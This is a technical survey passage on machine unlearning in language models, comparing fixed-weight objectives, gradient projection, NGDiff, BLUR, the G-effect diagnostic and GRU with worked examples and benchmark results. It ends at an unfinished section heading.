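At the minimum of any fixed-weight objective, the total gradient $g_f + \lambda g_r$ is zero. Unless both gradients vanish, their cosine is then $-1$, and $g_f$ is $\lambda$ times as long as $g_r$. So training on a weighted sum tends to produce gradient conflict as it approaches a minimum. A strongly negative cosine late in a run may only mean that the model has reached the compromise set by $\lambda$.

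### The Pareto front and the compromises a weighted sum misses

A model is Pareto optimal if no other model has a lower value for one loss without a higher value for the other. The Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that these models achieve. From any point on it, forgetting more means retaining less. When the losses are convex, minimizing a weighted sum of them can reach any point on the front with the right weights for that point, so no optimizer can do better. Neural network losses aren't convex, so this argument can fail for them.

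Suppose only three models are available, with these losses:

- Model A has a forgetting loss of 0 and a retain loss of 4.
- Model B has a forgetting loss of 4 and a retain loss of 0.
- Model C has 2.5 for both.

All three models are Pareto optimal. The weighted sums for A, B and C are $4\lambda$, $4$ and $2.5 + 2.5\lambda$. C beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.67, and beats B only if $\lambda$ is below 0.6, so C never has the lowest sum. As $\lambda$ rises past 1, the best model changes abruptly from A, with complete forgetting and heavy damage, to B, with no forgetting and no damage. If C's losses were 1.5 instead of 2.5, it would have the lowest sum at $\lambda = 1$. As *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains, minimizing a weighted sum reaches only the convex part of the front, so it misses any compromise on the non-convex part.

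Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that such dents occur in a linear network with one layer that all tasks share and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own best loss. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and the set of achievable losses consists of several curved surfaces. A balanced compromise can lie in a dent where these surfaces meet, and minimizing a weighted sum cannot reach it there.

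Hu and colleagues work out exactly when the weighted sum can reach the whole front, both for a single shared unit and for one fewer shared unit than there are tasks. With a single unit, it can do so if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can leave no pair negatively correlated. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. For randomly drawn tasks, the chance of meeting it shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

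Hu and colleagues checked the result on three tasks from a dataset of robot-arm movements. They fitted 100,000 models, each with random weights on the three task losses, and almost all the solutions favoured one or two tasks. An optimizer that looks for steps that lower every loss at once found balanced solutions that these models had missed. But Hu and colleagues say they don't aim to refute Xin and colleagues, whose findings on modern networks they consider valuable and not yet explained by theory.

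The failure also needs at least three tasks. With two, if the ideal predictions are negatively correlated, flipping the sign of one makes the correlation positive, so the condition always holds and the weighted sum can reach the whole front. Unlearning usually has two objectives, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid a fixed weight there. It becomes relevant if a developer wants to protect several abilities separately. The theorem also doesn't show that a fixed weight can reach the whole front in unlearning, because it assumes a linear model, the same inputs for every task, and training that minimises squared errors.

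The Pareto argument has a more basic problem in unlearning, because the gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound and the fixed-weight objective may therefore have no minimum. If it has none, the result depends on when training stops as well as on $\lambda$. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, add that Pareto optimality alone is a weak standard, since a model that remembers both the retain set and the forget set perfectly is also Pareto optimal. The losses are also averages, and Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) object in *How Hard Can It Be?* that minimising a weighted sum doesn't guarantee a specified improvement across all the forget and retain data.

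### Projection as a weight that changes at every step

Gradient surgery and weighted sums look like different kinds of method, but with two objectives they differ only in how they set the weight. The one-sided projection removes from $g_f$ its component along $g_r$:

$$g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r = g_f + \lambda_t\,g_r, \qquad \lambda_t = -\frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a weighted sum with weight $\lambda_t$. The projection recomputes this weight at every step and sets it to zero when the gradients don't conflict. Kurin and colleagues prove a similar result for PCGrad, which rescales both gradients.

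In the worked example, $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_f = (-3, 4)$, so $\lambda_t = 3$ and the step uses $(-3, 4) + 3\,(1, 0) = (0, 4)$. If $g_f$ doubles to $(-6, 8)$, the projection uses a weight of 6. A constant weight of 3 gives $(-3, 8)$, and with a step size of 0.1 the retain loss rises by 0.3. If $g_f$ halves to $(-1.5, 2)$, the constant weight of 3 is too large. The retain loss falls by 0.15, but the forgetting loss falls by only 0.175, compared with 0.4 under the projection.

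The weight can also be written as

$$\lambda_t = -\cos(g_f, g_r)\,\frac{\|g_f\|}{\|g_r\|}.$$

The weight on the retain loss has to rise when the gradients become more opposed, when the forgetting gradient grows, or when the retain gradient shrinks. The gradients' lengths can change a lot during unlearning, for instance as NPO's forgetting gradient shrinks.

A constant weight can still work. Any weight of at least $\lambda_t$ keeps the retain loss from rising, to first order, and the step still makes progress on forgetting as long as the weight is below $\|g_f\|^2 / (-g_f \cdot g_r)$. In the example this upper limit is $25/3$, or about 8.3, so any constant between 3 and 8.3 works for that step. After $g_f$ doubles, the range is 6 to 16.7, so a constant of 7 would have worked both times. The upper limit is always $1/\cos^2$ times the lower one, which is a factor of 100 at a cosine of $-0.1$,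 2.8 at $-0.6$ and only 1.2 at $-0.9$. A constant can therefore work under mild conflict even if the gradient lengths vary widely, but it fails when the gradients are strongly opposed and their relative lengths keep changing.

Xin and colleagues found that the implicit weights barely changed, which may explain why fixed weights worked well in translation. Whether the implicit weights change in unlearning is an empirical question.

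### Normalising the two gradients

Bu and colleagues proposed a simpler rule for the weight, called normalized gradient difference (NGDiff). It scales both gradients to length 1 and adds them:

$$g_{\text{NGDiff}} = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}.$$

Apart from the step length, this is a weighted sum with $\lambda_t = \|g_f\|/\|g_r\|$, or 5 in the worked example. This weight always falls inside the range that lowers both losses, unless the gradients are exactly opposed, in which case the step is zero. The method also chooses the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps it measures the retain loss a little ahead of and behind the current parameters, fits a parabola and moves to its lowest point, which partly accounts for curvature.

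They compared NGDiff with fixed weights on TOFU, using 10% of its fictitious authors as the forget set. The table gives verbatim memorization of the forget set (lower is better) followed by answer quality on the retain set (higher is better). Both are ROUGE scores that were at or very near 1 before unlearning.

| Model | Fixed, $\lambda = 9$ | Fixed, $\lambda = 1$ | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
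| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

A third fixed weight, $\lambda = 1/9$, reduced answer quality to zero on every model except Mistral-7B. A fixed weight doesn't transfer between models. With $\lambda = 9$, Falcon-1B forgot almost everything, while Phi-1.5, a model of similar size, forgot very little. NGDiff adapted to each model without a new weight, although on Falcon-1B it did no better than the best fixed weight on these two measures.

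The table is weaker evidence that constants can't match NGDiff. Successive weights differ by a factor of nine, and on Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B the outcome changes from heavy damage to little forgetting somewhere between 1 and 9, so any good compromise would lie in that range. For Phi-1.5, Bu and colleagues plotted results for more weights. With a weight of about 2.3, the model also forgot the data but retained less than with NGDiff. The results tables for the other models contain only the three weights. On Mistral-7B, $\lambda = 1$ hardly changed the model, which could also mean that the learning rate was too low.

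Bu and colleagues separated the effect of the weighting rule from that of the automatic learning rate, again on Phi-1.5. With a manually tuned rate, NGDiff's answer quality was 0.61, compared with 0.75 for the full method and 0.31 for $\lambda = 1$, and memorization was about as low in all three cases. Most of the gain over that constant therefore came from the weighting rule. Still, three weights are far fewer than the nine that Xin and colleagues tried with six learning rates each. The compute required does little to justify testing so few, since an unlearning run can take a few dozen steps, while Xin and colleagues' translation runs took hundreds of thousands.

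### Putting forgetting first

Reisizadeh and colleagues reject the idea of a compromise. They argue that when the law or safety requires a removal, incomplete forgetting is unacceptable, so a developer should first find all the models that minimise the forgetting loss and then pick the one among them with the lowest retain loss. They call this a bi-level problem. Their algorithm, BLUR, approximates it with the update

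$$u = \gamma\,g_f + g_r - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. It leaves the forgetting gradient whole and projects the retain gradient, so retention never slows forgetting to first order. This is the opposite priority from a projection that protects the retain set.

They argue against a fixed weight using a one-parameter example with a retain loss of $(\theta - 2)^2$ and a forgetting loss of $|\theta - 1| + |\theta + 1|$. The forgetting loss is lowest anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, so the bi-level answer is $\theta = 1$. They note that the weighted sum gives $\theta = 2$ when the forgetting loss has zero weight, and allows any point between $-1$ and $1$ when it has infinite weight. But every finite weight of 1 or more gives exactly $\theta = 1$. The example therefore shows only that the weight has to be large enough, which is a much weaker claim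 than that a fixed weight doesn't work.

Their measurements on real gradients are more relevant. They trained Llama-2-7B with NPO and $\lambda = 1$ on the MUSE news articles, and the combined update kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5, 1.5 or 2 gave similar results. The cosine between the two gradients stayed mostly negative, which is expected when any weighted sum nears its compromise. The switching suggests that the relation between the gradients is less stable than in the translation experiments, although random variation between small batches could cause some of the switching.

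BLUR is also a weighted sum with a changing weight. The next table compares the rules on the worked example. Each step is scaled so that $g_f$ has a coefficient of 1. The step size is 0.1, and $\gamma = 1$ for BLUR.

| Rule | Weight on $g_r$ | Weight if $g_f$ doubles | Retain loss | Forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUR | 0.89 | 0.94 | +0.21 | −2.23 |
| Fixed, $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 1 | +0.20 | −2.20 |
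| One-sided projection | 3 | 6 | 0 | −1.60 |
| NGDiff | 5 | 10 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

As long as the forgetting gradient $g_f$ is much longer than the retain gradient, BLUR's weight stays close to $1/\gamma$, even if $g_f$ doubles, and BLUR acts almost like a fixed-weight objective. The two differ once $g_f$ becomes small, because BLUR's update then consists mostly of the projected retain gradient, which can repair retained abilities without undoing the forgetting. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw this pattern with the news articles, where verbatim memorization dropped to zero first and retained knowledge recovered afterwards.

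The paper's fairest comparisons of BLUR with a fixed weight keep the losses the same and change only the update. On the news articles, NPO with a fixed weight scored 43.9 for knowledge of the forget set and 37.5 for the retain set, while BLUR with NPO's loss scored 29.0 and 46.7. The original model scored 55.2 on the retain set, so BLUR cut the drop in retained knowledge by about half while forgetting more. PrivLeak, which is ideally zero, stayed at about 109 for both. On TOFU, where Llama-3.2-1B had to forget 10% of the authors, BLUR raised forget quality from 0.08 to 0.91 and model utility from 0.51 to 0.55. On WMDP, BLUR with RMU's loss lowered biosecurity accuracy from 31.2% to 26.9%, close to guessing, while MMLU stayed at about 57%.

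The gains are large, especially for retained news knowledge, but the tuning of the fixed-weight methods is harder to judge. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran gradient difference with several weights on the news articles, but the tables give each fixed-weight method only one row, and the paper leaves most details of the settings to an appendix. The most informative baseline would be NPO with $\lambda$ fixed at $1/\gamma$, since BLUR spends part of its run near that weight. If this baseline still lost to BLUR, BLUR's advantage would have to come from the projection.

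### A claimed proof that correction beats fixed weights

*Machine Unlearning via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting and Multi-stage Objective Optimization*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, offers a proof that direction correction is better than fixed weights. The proof starts with two conflicting gradients of unit length. The corrected step subtracts from each gradient some or all of its component along the other, then mixes the results with a weight. The proof compares this step with an uncorrected mix at the same weight. When the weight on forgetting is above a certain threshold, the corrected step scores at least as well as the uncorrected one on both retention and forgetting.

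The proof is limited because it compares the corrected step with a fixed-weight step at the same weight. In the worked example, the unit gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and an equal mix gives $(0.2, 0.4)$. Fully correcting both gradients gives $(0.32, 0.64)$, which scores higher on both objectives. But this is the equal mix multiplied by 1.6, so a larger learning rate would have given the fixed weight the same improvement. At other settings the corrected step has a different direction, but it always equals a weighted sum of the two gradients with some other weight, so the proof can't show that it beats the best constant weight for that step.

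The forgetting score is also unusual because it counts only movement at right angles to the retain gradient. If the correction applies only to the forgetting gradient, the equal mix becomes $(0.5, 0.4)$. The retention score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the forgetting score stays at 0.4, which is a strict improvement by the proof's criteria. But first-order progress on the forgetting loss itself falls from 0.20 to 0.02 per unit of step size, so the correction trades forgetting for retention.

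The experiments are on image classifiers, so they provide little direct evidence about language models. One test removed a random 10% of the training images from Tiny ImageNet and measured the average distance from a retrained model over four accuracy measures. With a ResNet-18 network, the distance was 8.87 points for the new method, 14.34 for the next best and 18.51 for NegGrad+, which reverses the gradient on forget examples and is the baseline most similar to gradient difference. With a vision transformer, the distances were much smaller, at 1.22, 1.71 and 2.71 points. The paper doesn't show that the baselines were tuned as thoroughly as the new method. For the main random-forgetting and class-forgetting tasks, the supplement lists a single learning rate and weight decay for each baseline and no mixing weight for NegGrad+, and the sensitivity study covers only the new method.

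On the ResNet-18, the better average also obscures a side effect of the new method, a loss of about 12 points of general accuracy. Test accuracy was 51.7% after the new method, 63.8% after NegGrad+ and 63.4% for the retrained model. The new method came closer to the retrained model overall because it forgot more.

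## Measuring damage by training step and by layer with the G-effect

A retention score at the end of a run shows how much ability a model lost, but not when the loss happened or which layers it came from. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues used gradient dot products to measure the updates' effects by training step and by layer. They did not use the products to correct the updates.

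They call their measure the G-effect, short for gradient effect. At each training step, it is the dot product of the forgetting gradient with the gradient of the ordinary loss on some set of examples. The unlearning G-effect uses the forget set and the retaining G-effect uses the retain set:

$$e_u = g_f \cdot \nabla L(D_f), \qquad e_r = g_f \cdot g_r.$$

A small step of size $h$ changes the two losses by about $-h\,e_u$ and $-h\,e_r$. A good method should therefore have a strongly negative unlearning G-effect, so that the loss on the forget set rises, and a retaining G-effect of zero or more. In the worked example of gradient ascent, the ordinary gradient on the forget data is $(3, -4)$. The unlearning G-effect is $-25$, as intended, but the retaining G-effect is $-3$, so the step also does damage by raising the loss on the retained data.

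### What happened under gradient ascent

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of the TOFU authors in five passes through the forget set, or about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the unlearning G-effect fell to about $-350{,}000$, which suggests very strong forgetting, but the retaining G-effect also fell.

The unlearning value is less informative than it looks. Gradient ascent minimises the negative of the ordinary loss, so if both losses average over the examples in the same way,

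$$e_u = -\|\nabla L(D_f)\|^2.$$

For gradient ascent, the unlearning G-effect equals minus the squared length of the gradient, so it can never be positive, and the cosine between the two gradients is always $-1$. A value of $-350{,}000$ means only that the gradient was about 590 units long. The curve therefore shows only gradient size, and only the retaining G-effect contains information about direction.

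Late in training, values close to zero can give the impression that the model has recovered. But each value describes a single step, and the damage adds up:

$$L_r(\text{end}) - L_r(\text{start}) \approx -\sum_t h_t\, e_r^{(t)}.$$

Suppose the retaining G-effect is $-5$, $-40$, $-10$, $0$ and $0$ over five steps of equal size $h$. The expected rise in the retain loss is $55h$. The last two steps don't reverse any of this rise, because that would take positive values. A developer who checked for conflict only at the end of this run would find almost none, even though the model had already lost much of its ability.

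The G-effect is a dot product, which is a sum over parameters, so Wang and colleagues could also split it by layer. It showed the most damage in the shallow layers, which are closest to the input. This may be because these layers do general processing that almost any text depends on. But a layer can also have a larger G-effect because its gradients are longer or because it has more parameters. Comparing the cosine between the two gradients in each layer would help separate these explanations.

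### The inverse-confidence term

Wang and colleagues trace the runaway to a factor in the gradient of the log-probability. For a token with probability $p$,

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor $1/p$, the inverse confidence, grows as the model forgets the token and $p$ shrinks. In the gradient-ascent run it went above $10^{17}$.

An inverse confidence of $10^{17}$ doesn't make the gradient $10^{17}$ times longer, because $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$. A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of $\log p$ in the token's own logit is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1. The problem is that gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens whose probability is already low, and hardly at all on those whose probability is still high.

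Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues propose as a remedy, multiplies each token's term by a power of its probability:

$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\log p_i\right].$$

The gradient computation treats the weight $p_i^{\alpha}$ as a constant. With $\alpha = 0$ the method reduces to gradient ascent, and with $\alpha = 1$ the weight exactly cancels the inverse confidence. The table shows the size of each method's gradient with respect to a token's own logit.

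| Token probability | Inverse confidence | Gradient ascent | WGA, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| $10^{-17}$ | $10^{17}$ | 1.00 | $10^{-17}$ |

Under WGA, the push fades once the model gives the token almost no probability. Because the slope with respect to the logits is capped, inverse confidence alone can't explain a gradient with a norm of 590. Some of that size must come from how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, which can change as the model moves away from its starting point.

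### NPO, RMU and the retain terms

NPO also gives an answer less weight as its probability falls, and its G-effects were much smaller than those of gradient ascent. It did less damage to the retain set but also caused less forgetting. How quickly the weight falls depends on the constant $\beta$. If an answer's probability has fallen a thousandfold, its weight is 0.002 with $\beta = 1$ but 0.67 with $\beta = 0.1$.

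NPO also applies one weight to the whole answer. If the probability of one name in the answer drops sharply, so does the probability of the whole answer, and the weight falls for every token, including those the model still predicts as well as before. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version, TNPO, that computes a separate weight for each token.

For RMU, the unlearning G-effect is a real test, because RMU's activation-based loss doesn't guarantee that the ordinary loss on the forget set will rise. A positive value at some step would mean that the update was making the forget text more likely. The layer breakdown is also different, because RMU's loss depends on the activations at one chosen layer. Later layers don't affect those activations, so their gradient and G-effect are exactly zero. That zero doesn't show that the later layers still work properly, since they now receive altered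 input.

Wang and colleagues also measured the G-effect of regularisers, the terms that researchers add to the loss to protect retained abilities. Because dot products are linear, the G-effect of a combined loss is the sum of the G-effects of its parts. If the regulariser is the ordinary retain loss with weight $\lambda$, it adds $\lambda\|g_r\|^2$ to the retaining G-effect. This term is never negative, so to first order it cannot harm retention. In the worked example, a weight of 3 cancels the expected damage and reduces forgetting by 36%, as the one-sided projection does.

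Another common regulariser is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original model's. At the first step the two models are identical, so this term has zero gradient and contributes nothing to the G-effect. Measuring the G-effect only on the original model would therefore not show the protection that the term provides once the model has changed.

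### Gradient size, optimizer and cost

The retaining G-effect is a dot product, so it depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. A deep trough in the curve can come from more opposed gradients or from longer ones. With the unlearning G-effect at $-350{,}000$, a cosine of only $-0.01$ would give a retaining G-effect of about $-5.9$ times the length of the retain gradient. Plotting the cosine next to the G-effect would show how much of a change is due to direction. Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked cosines in their work on BLUR.

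The G-effect also overstates how much the size of the raw gradient affects training. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW and gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length before the optimizer uses it. If the limit were 1, a gradient of length 590 would be cut to length 1, and under plain gradient descent the expected damage would be 590 times smaller than the unclipped G-effect indicates. AdamW then rescales the step again, so a more faithful diagnostic would take the dot product of $g_r$ with the change the optimizer made to the parameters.

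This rescaling also makes the sum over layers less reliable. Suppose one layer contributes $-8$ to the retaining G-effect and another contributes $+7$. The sum is $-1$, which looks like slight damage. If the optimizer halves the step in the first layer, the sum becomes $+3$, and the update improves retention. If it halves the step in the second layer instead, the sum becomes $-4.5$. Listing the contributions by layer shows that two large effects nearly cancel, but effects can also cancel within a layer, for instance between attention heads.

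Averaging over the retain set hides damage in the same way. A step that badly damages one subject and slightly improves many others can have a retaining G-effect of zero. Researchers can compute a separate value for each group of retain examples, but each group needs its own gradient.

Computing the G-effect takes an acceptable amount of compute for studying a method but a lot for routine monitoring. Removing 5% of TOFU leaves 3,800 retain questions and 200 forget questions. Computing the retain gradient on all 3,800 at each of 60 steps would mean processing 228,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for five passes of plain gradient ascent. Using a small random sample of retain questions would reduce the compute but make the estimate noisier. A single gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model also takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision.

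### Do the predictions match measured losses of ability?

If the inverse-confidence diagnosis is right, methods with a brake should do less damage than gradient ascent with a retain term. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) report newer scores to compare with this prediction in *Learning What to Forget*. They tuned each method separately and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge the answers, including answers to reworded questions. The methods had to remove 10% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B in one test, and knowledge of ten real public figures from Phi-3-Mini in the other, RWKU. The table gives the percentage drop in the judge's scores on each set of questions.

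| Method | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, retain set | RWKU, forget set | RWKU, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 78.0 | 26.1 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | not tested | not tested |

The prediction holds up well on TOFU, where NPO and WGA both forgot more than gradient difference and lost much less on the retain set. On RWKU, WGA also did less damage than gradient difference, though it forgot slightly less. NPO doesn't fit the prediction there, since it forgot far less than gradient difference and still did slightly more damage. A shrinking weight therefore doesn't guarantee a better trade-off on real knowledge. Each result comes from a single final run, and the retention scores are hard to compare directly because the methods forgot different amounts.

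Rankings of unlearning methods can depend on how well each method was tuned. Yüce and colleagues found that RMU became highly competitive on TOFU once they tuned it adequately, contrary to earlier literature. The G-effect of a badly tuned run may therefore reveal little about the method itself.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not fully predict a network's behaviour. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several methods to remove a class of handwritten digits from a small network, and matched the forget loss of each resulting network to that of a retrained one. The networks still differed widely in their predictions and in their accuracy on the removed class.

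Their theory suggests one reason why a raw dot product can mislead. For linear regression, they worked out exactly how far the outputs of a model trained with gradient difference end up from those of a retrained model. The transfer from forget examples to retain examples depends on

$$K_{rf} = X_r H_r^{-1} X_f^{\top},$$

where the rows of $X_r$ and $X_f$ are the retain and forget inputs, and $H_r$ is the curvature of the retain loss. The raw overlap between the inputs, $X_r X_f^{\top}$, lacks the middle factor. Suppose the curvature is 100 in the first parameter and 1 in the second, and the forget input is $(1, 1)$. The retain inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a raw overlap of 1 with it, but their entries in $K_{rf}$ are 0.01 and 1. The retain data hold the first parameter firmly in place, so forgetting moves it much less by the end of training. The formula is exact only for linear regression,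 and Zhao and colleagues extend it to other networks by approximation.

### Gradient similarity in knowledge editing

Before the G-effect was introduced, researchers had compared gradients with changes in individual facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied knowledge editing, where researchers change one fact in a model and hope that related facts change too. For example, an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen should also add Arabic to the languages the model lists for him. These related changes, called ripple effects, succeeded less than half the time, even on the simplest task in a standard benchmark.

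Qin and colleagues defined GradSim as the cosine between the gradients of the original fact and the related fact. They used the gradient of the answer's probability rather than its logarithm, but for a single answer the cosine is the same because the two gradients differ only by the factor $1/p$. They then edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and measured how well the related facts changed to match the edits. The correlation between this measure and GradSim reached 0.85. However, the data formed two clusters, probably successful and failed edits, and a gap between clusters can by itself produce a high correlation.

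The failure cases show that gradient similarity reflects shared parameters more than logical relationships. The gradients for "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" were very similar, and after the edit the models completed both sentences with "Syria". In a bilingual model, the gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese had a cosine similarity near zero, and an edit made in one language seldom carried over to the other.

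Qin and colleagues report the result most relevant to side effects in their appendix. They found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability on facts that an edit should have left alone. This doesn't contradict the first-order estimate, because that estimate uses the actual parameter change. GradSim instead uses the gradient of the old fact, which neither editing method has to follow. But the result does mean that gradient similarity between two facts is a poor predictor of accidental damage. Qin and colleagues also note that they established only a correlation, not a cause.

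*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" to mean accidental damage from editing, and reports that even a leading editing method had severe consequences for 16.51% of unrelated facts.

### Damage that no update could avoid

A negative retaining G-effect shows that the chosen update does harm, but another update might have achieved the same forgetting without that harm. Chen and colleagues find the step that leaves the retain loss lowest among all steps no longer than $R$ that raise the forget loss by at least $Q$.

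Let $q = Q / (R\,\|g_f\|)$ be the required forgetting as a share of the most that a step of length $R$ could achieve. For gradient ascent, their condition for unavoidable damage can be written as

$$-\cos(g_f, g_r) > \sqrt{1 - q^2}.$$

In the worked example the cosine is $-0.6$, so to first order, a step can achieve up to 80% of the forgetting possible for its length without raising the retain loss. Damage is unavoidable only if the developer demands more than that. The G-effect of gradient ascent is negative in both cases.

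Chen and colleagues measure hardness by the dot product of the two ordinary gradients. They prove that the lowest achievable retain loss never falls as this dot product increases, as long as both gradient lengths stay fixed. If the lengths change, the problem can become easier even though the dot product increases. In the worked example, with $R = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.25$, the best step lowers the retain loss by about 0.039. Making the forgetting gradient ten times as long raises the dot product from 3 to 30, but the best step then lowers the retain loss by 0.077, because a smaller movement is enough to forget the required amount.

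Yüce and colleagues drop the restriction to small steps. They define "retain conflict" for a set $A$ of tokens in the forget set as

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta \left[ L_r(\theta) - L_r^{*} + \sum_{i \in A} \left( \ell_i(\theta) - \ell^{\min} \right) \right],$$

where $L_r$ is summed over the retain tokens, $L_r^{*}$ is its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ is the forgetting loss on token $i$, and $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest value of that loss on any token. The minimum runs over all possible parameters, so $\kappa$ is the cost of the best achievable compromise. A name or a date should have low conflict, since the model can lose it and still predict ordinary text. A comma or "the" should have high conflict.

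The earlier one-parameter example, with a retain loss of $\theta^2$ and a forgetting loss of $(\theta - 1)^2$, shows how this differs from a local gradient. The losses have their smallest sum, 0.5, at $\theta = 0.5$, so the conflict is 0.5. At $\theta = 0$, where a model trained only on the retain data would start, the retain gradient is zero and so is the retaining G-effect. The local test therefore detects no conflict, even though complete forgetting and full retention are incompatible.

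The definition requires a forgetting loss that is bounded below, which rules out plain gradient ascent. Yüce and colleagues use $p^\beta \log p$ and let the gradient pass through the weight $p^\beta$ as well. This loss is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, and when $p$ is below that value, the update raises it.

Computing $\kappa$ directly would take a full optimization for every token. Yüce and colleagues avoid this by minimising the combined loss over both the parameters and the choice of tokens. They prove that the best possible solution selects exactly the tokens the model can forget with little damage, assuming that these are cleanly separated from the rest and that the number to forget is known. In practice, they train a simple linear scorer on the model's internal activations, alternating between updating the scorer and updating the model. Training may not find the best possible solution,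 and the scores are only a learned proxy for $\kappa$.

Labels mark which tokens in each answer carry the knowledge to forget. Given a random labelled token and a random unlabelled token from the same answer, the scorer ranks the labelled one higher about 75% of the time. WGA's weight does so only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably because function words are easy to predict and their high probability gives them a large weight.

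WGA still worked on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where Yüce and colleagues scored each method by subtracting the percentage drop on the retain set from the drop on the forget set. WGA scored 41.5 without any information about which tokens mattered, while gradient ascent restricted to the correctly labelled tokens scored 39.5. Combining the labels with the loss that has a floor raised the score to 86.2, and their full method, which uses learned scores, reached 78.1. Choosing the right tokens helped a great deal only when the loss also stopped pushing on tokens the model had already forgotten.

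## Removing the conflicting part of the forgetting update

The G-effect shows when an update damages retained abilities but does not change the update. Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU), which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, compares the same two gradients at every step and changes the update if they conflict.

The method was motivated by an observation on the 5% TOFU task. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the cosine between the forgetting and retain gradients dropped sharply while the retain loss rose. With the correction, the cosine and the retain loss both stayed stable.

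These curves don't show that conflict caused the damage, because damage can also cause conflict. Suppose the model starts at a minimum of the retain loss, as a well-trained model nearly does. The retain gradient is zero there, so the forgetting gradient has nothing to oppose. The first step moves the parameters by $-h\,g_f$, and the retain gradient becomes about $-h\,H_r\,g_f$, where $H_r$ is the curvature of the retain loss. If the forgetting gradient has hardly changed, its dot product with this new retain gradient is

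$$-h\,g_f^{\top} H_r\,g_f,$$

which is negative whenever the retain loss curves upwards along the step. Lowering the retain loss would now mean going back, while the forgetting update goes on. A falling cosine therefore partly reflects damage that has already happened. It is a good reason to correct the next step, but a poor early warning.

### The correction

GRU looks for the vector closest to $g_f$ that doesn't conflict with the retain gradient:

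$$\min_{\tilde g_f}\ \|\tilde g_f - g_f\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g_f \cdot g_r \geq 0.$$

This is GEM's problem with a single earlier task, so the solution is the one-sided projection, applied only when the gradients conflict:

$$\tilde g_f = g_f + \frac{\max(-g_f \cdot g_r,\ 0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

Wang and colleagues add two safeguards because a retain gradient from a batch of 32 examples is noisy. The first is a moving average,

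$$\bar g_r^{(t)} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r^{(t-1)} + \gamma\,g_r^{(t)},$$

which replaces $g_r$ in the formula. A small $\gamma$ averages over many recent batches, but the older gradients come from parameters that the model has since left. The second safeguard is gradient clipping, which limits the corrected gradient to a length of $\tau$.

Their own tests on 5% TOFU with Llama-2-7B give little support for the moving average. With gradient ascent, model utility rose from 0.45 at $\gamma = 0.01$ to 0.58 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the average is almost the same as the current batch, and forget quality got only slightly worse. With NPO, utility was highest without any averaging. Clipping mostly trades utility against forget quality. With gradient ascent, $\tau = 0.001$ left the model almost unchanged, while $\tau = 10$ gave the best forget quality and the lowest utility.

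With gradient difference, the correction had no effect for $\gamma$ of 0.8 or more. The loss already includes a retain term, so the combined gradient probably never conflicted with the retain gradient. When a conflict does remain and $\bar g_r$ equals the current retain gradient, the projection cancels the retain term's effect on the step. In the worked example, GRU turns the gradient-difference vector $(-2, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$, the same result as for gradient ascent.

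### What the theorems guarantee

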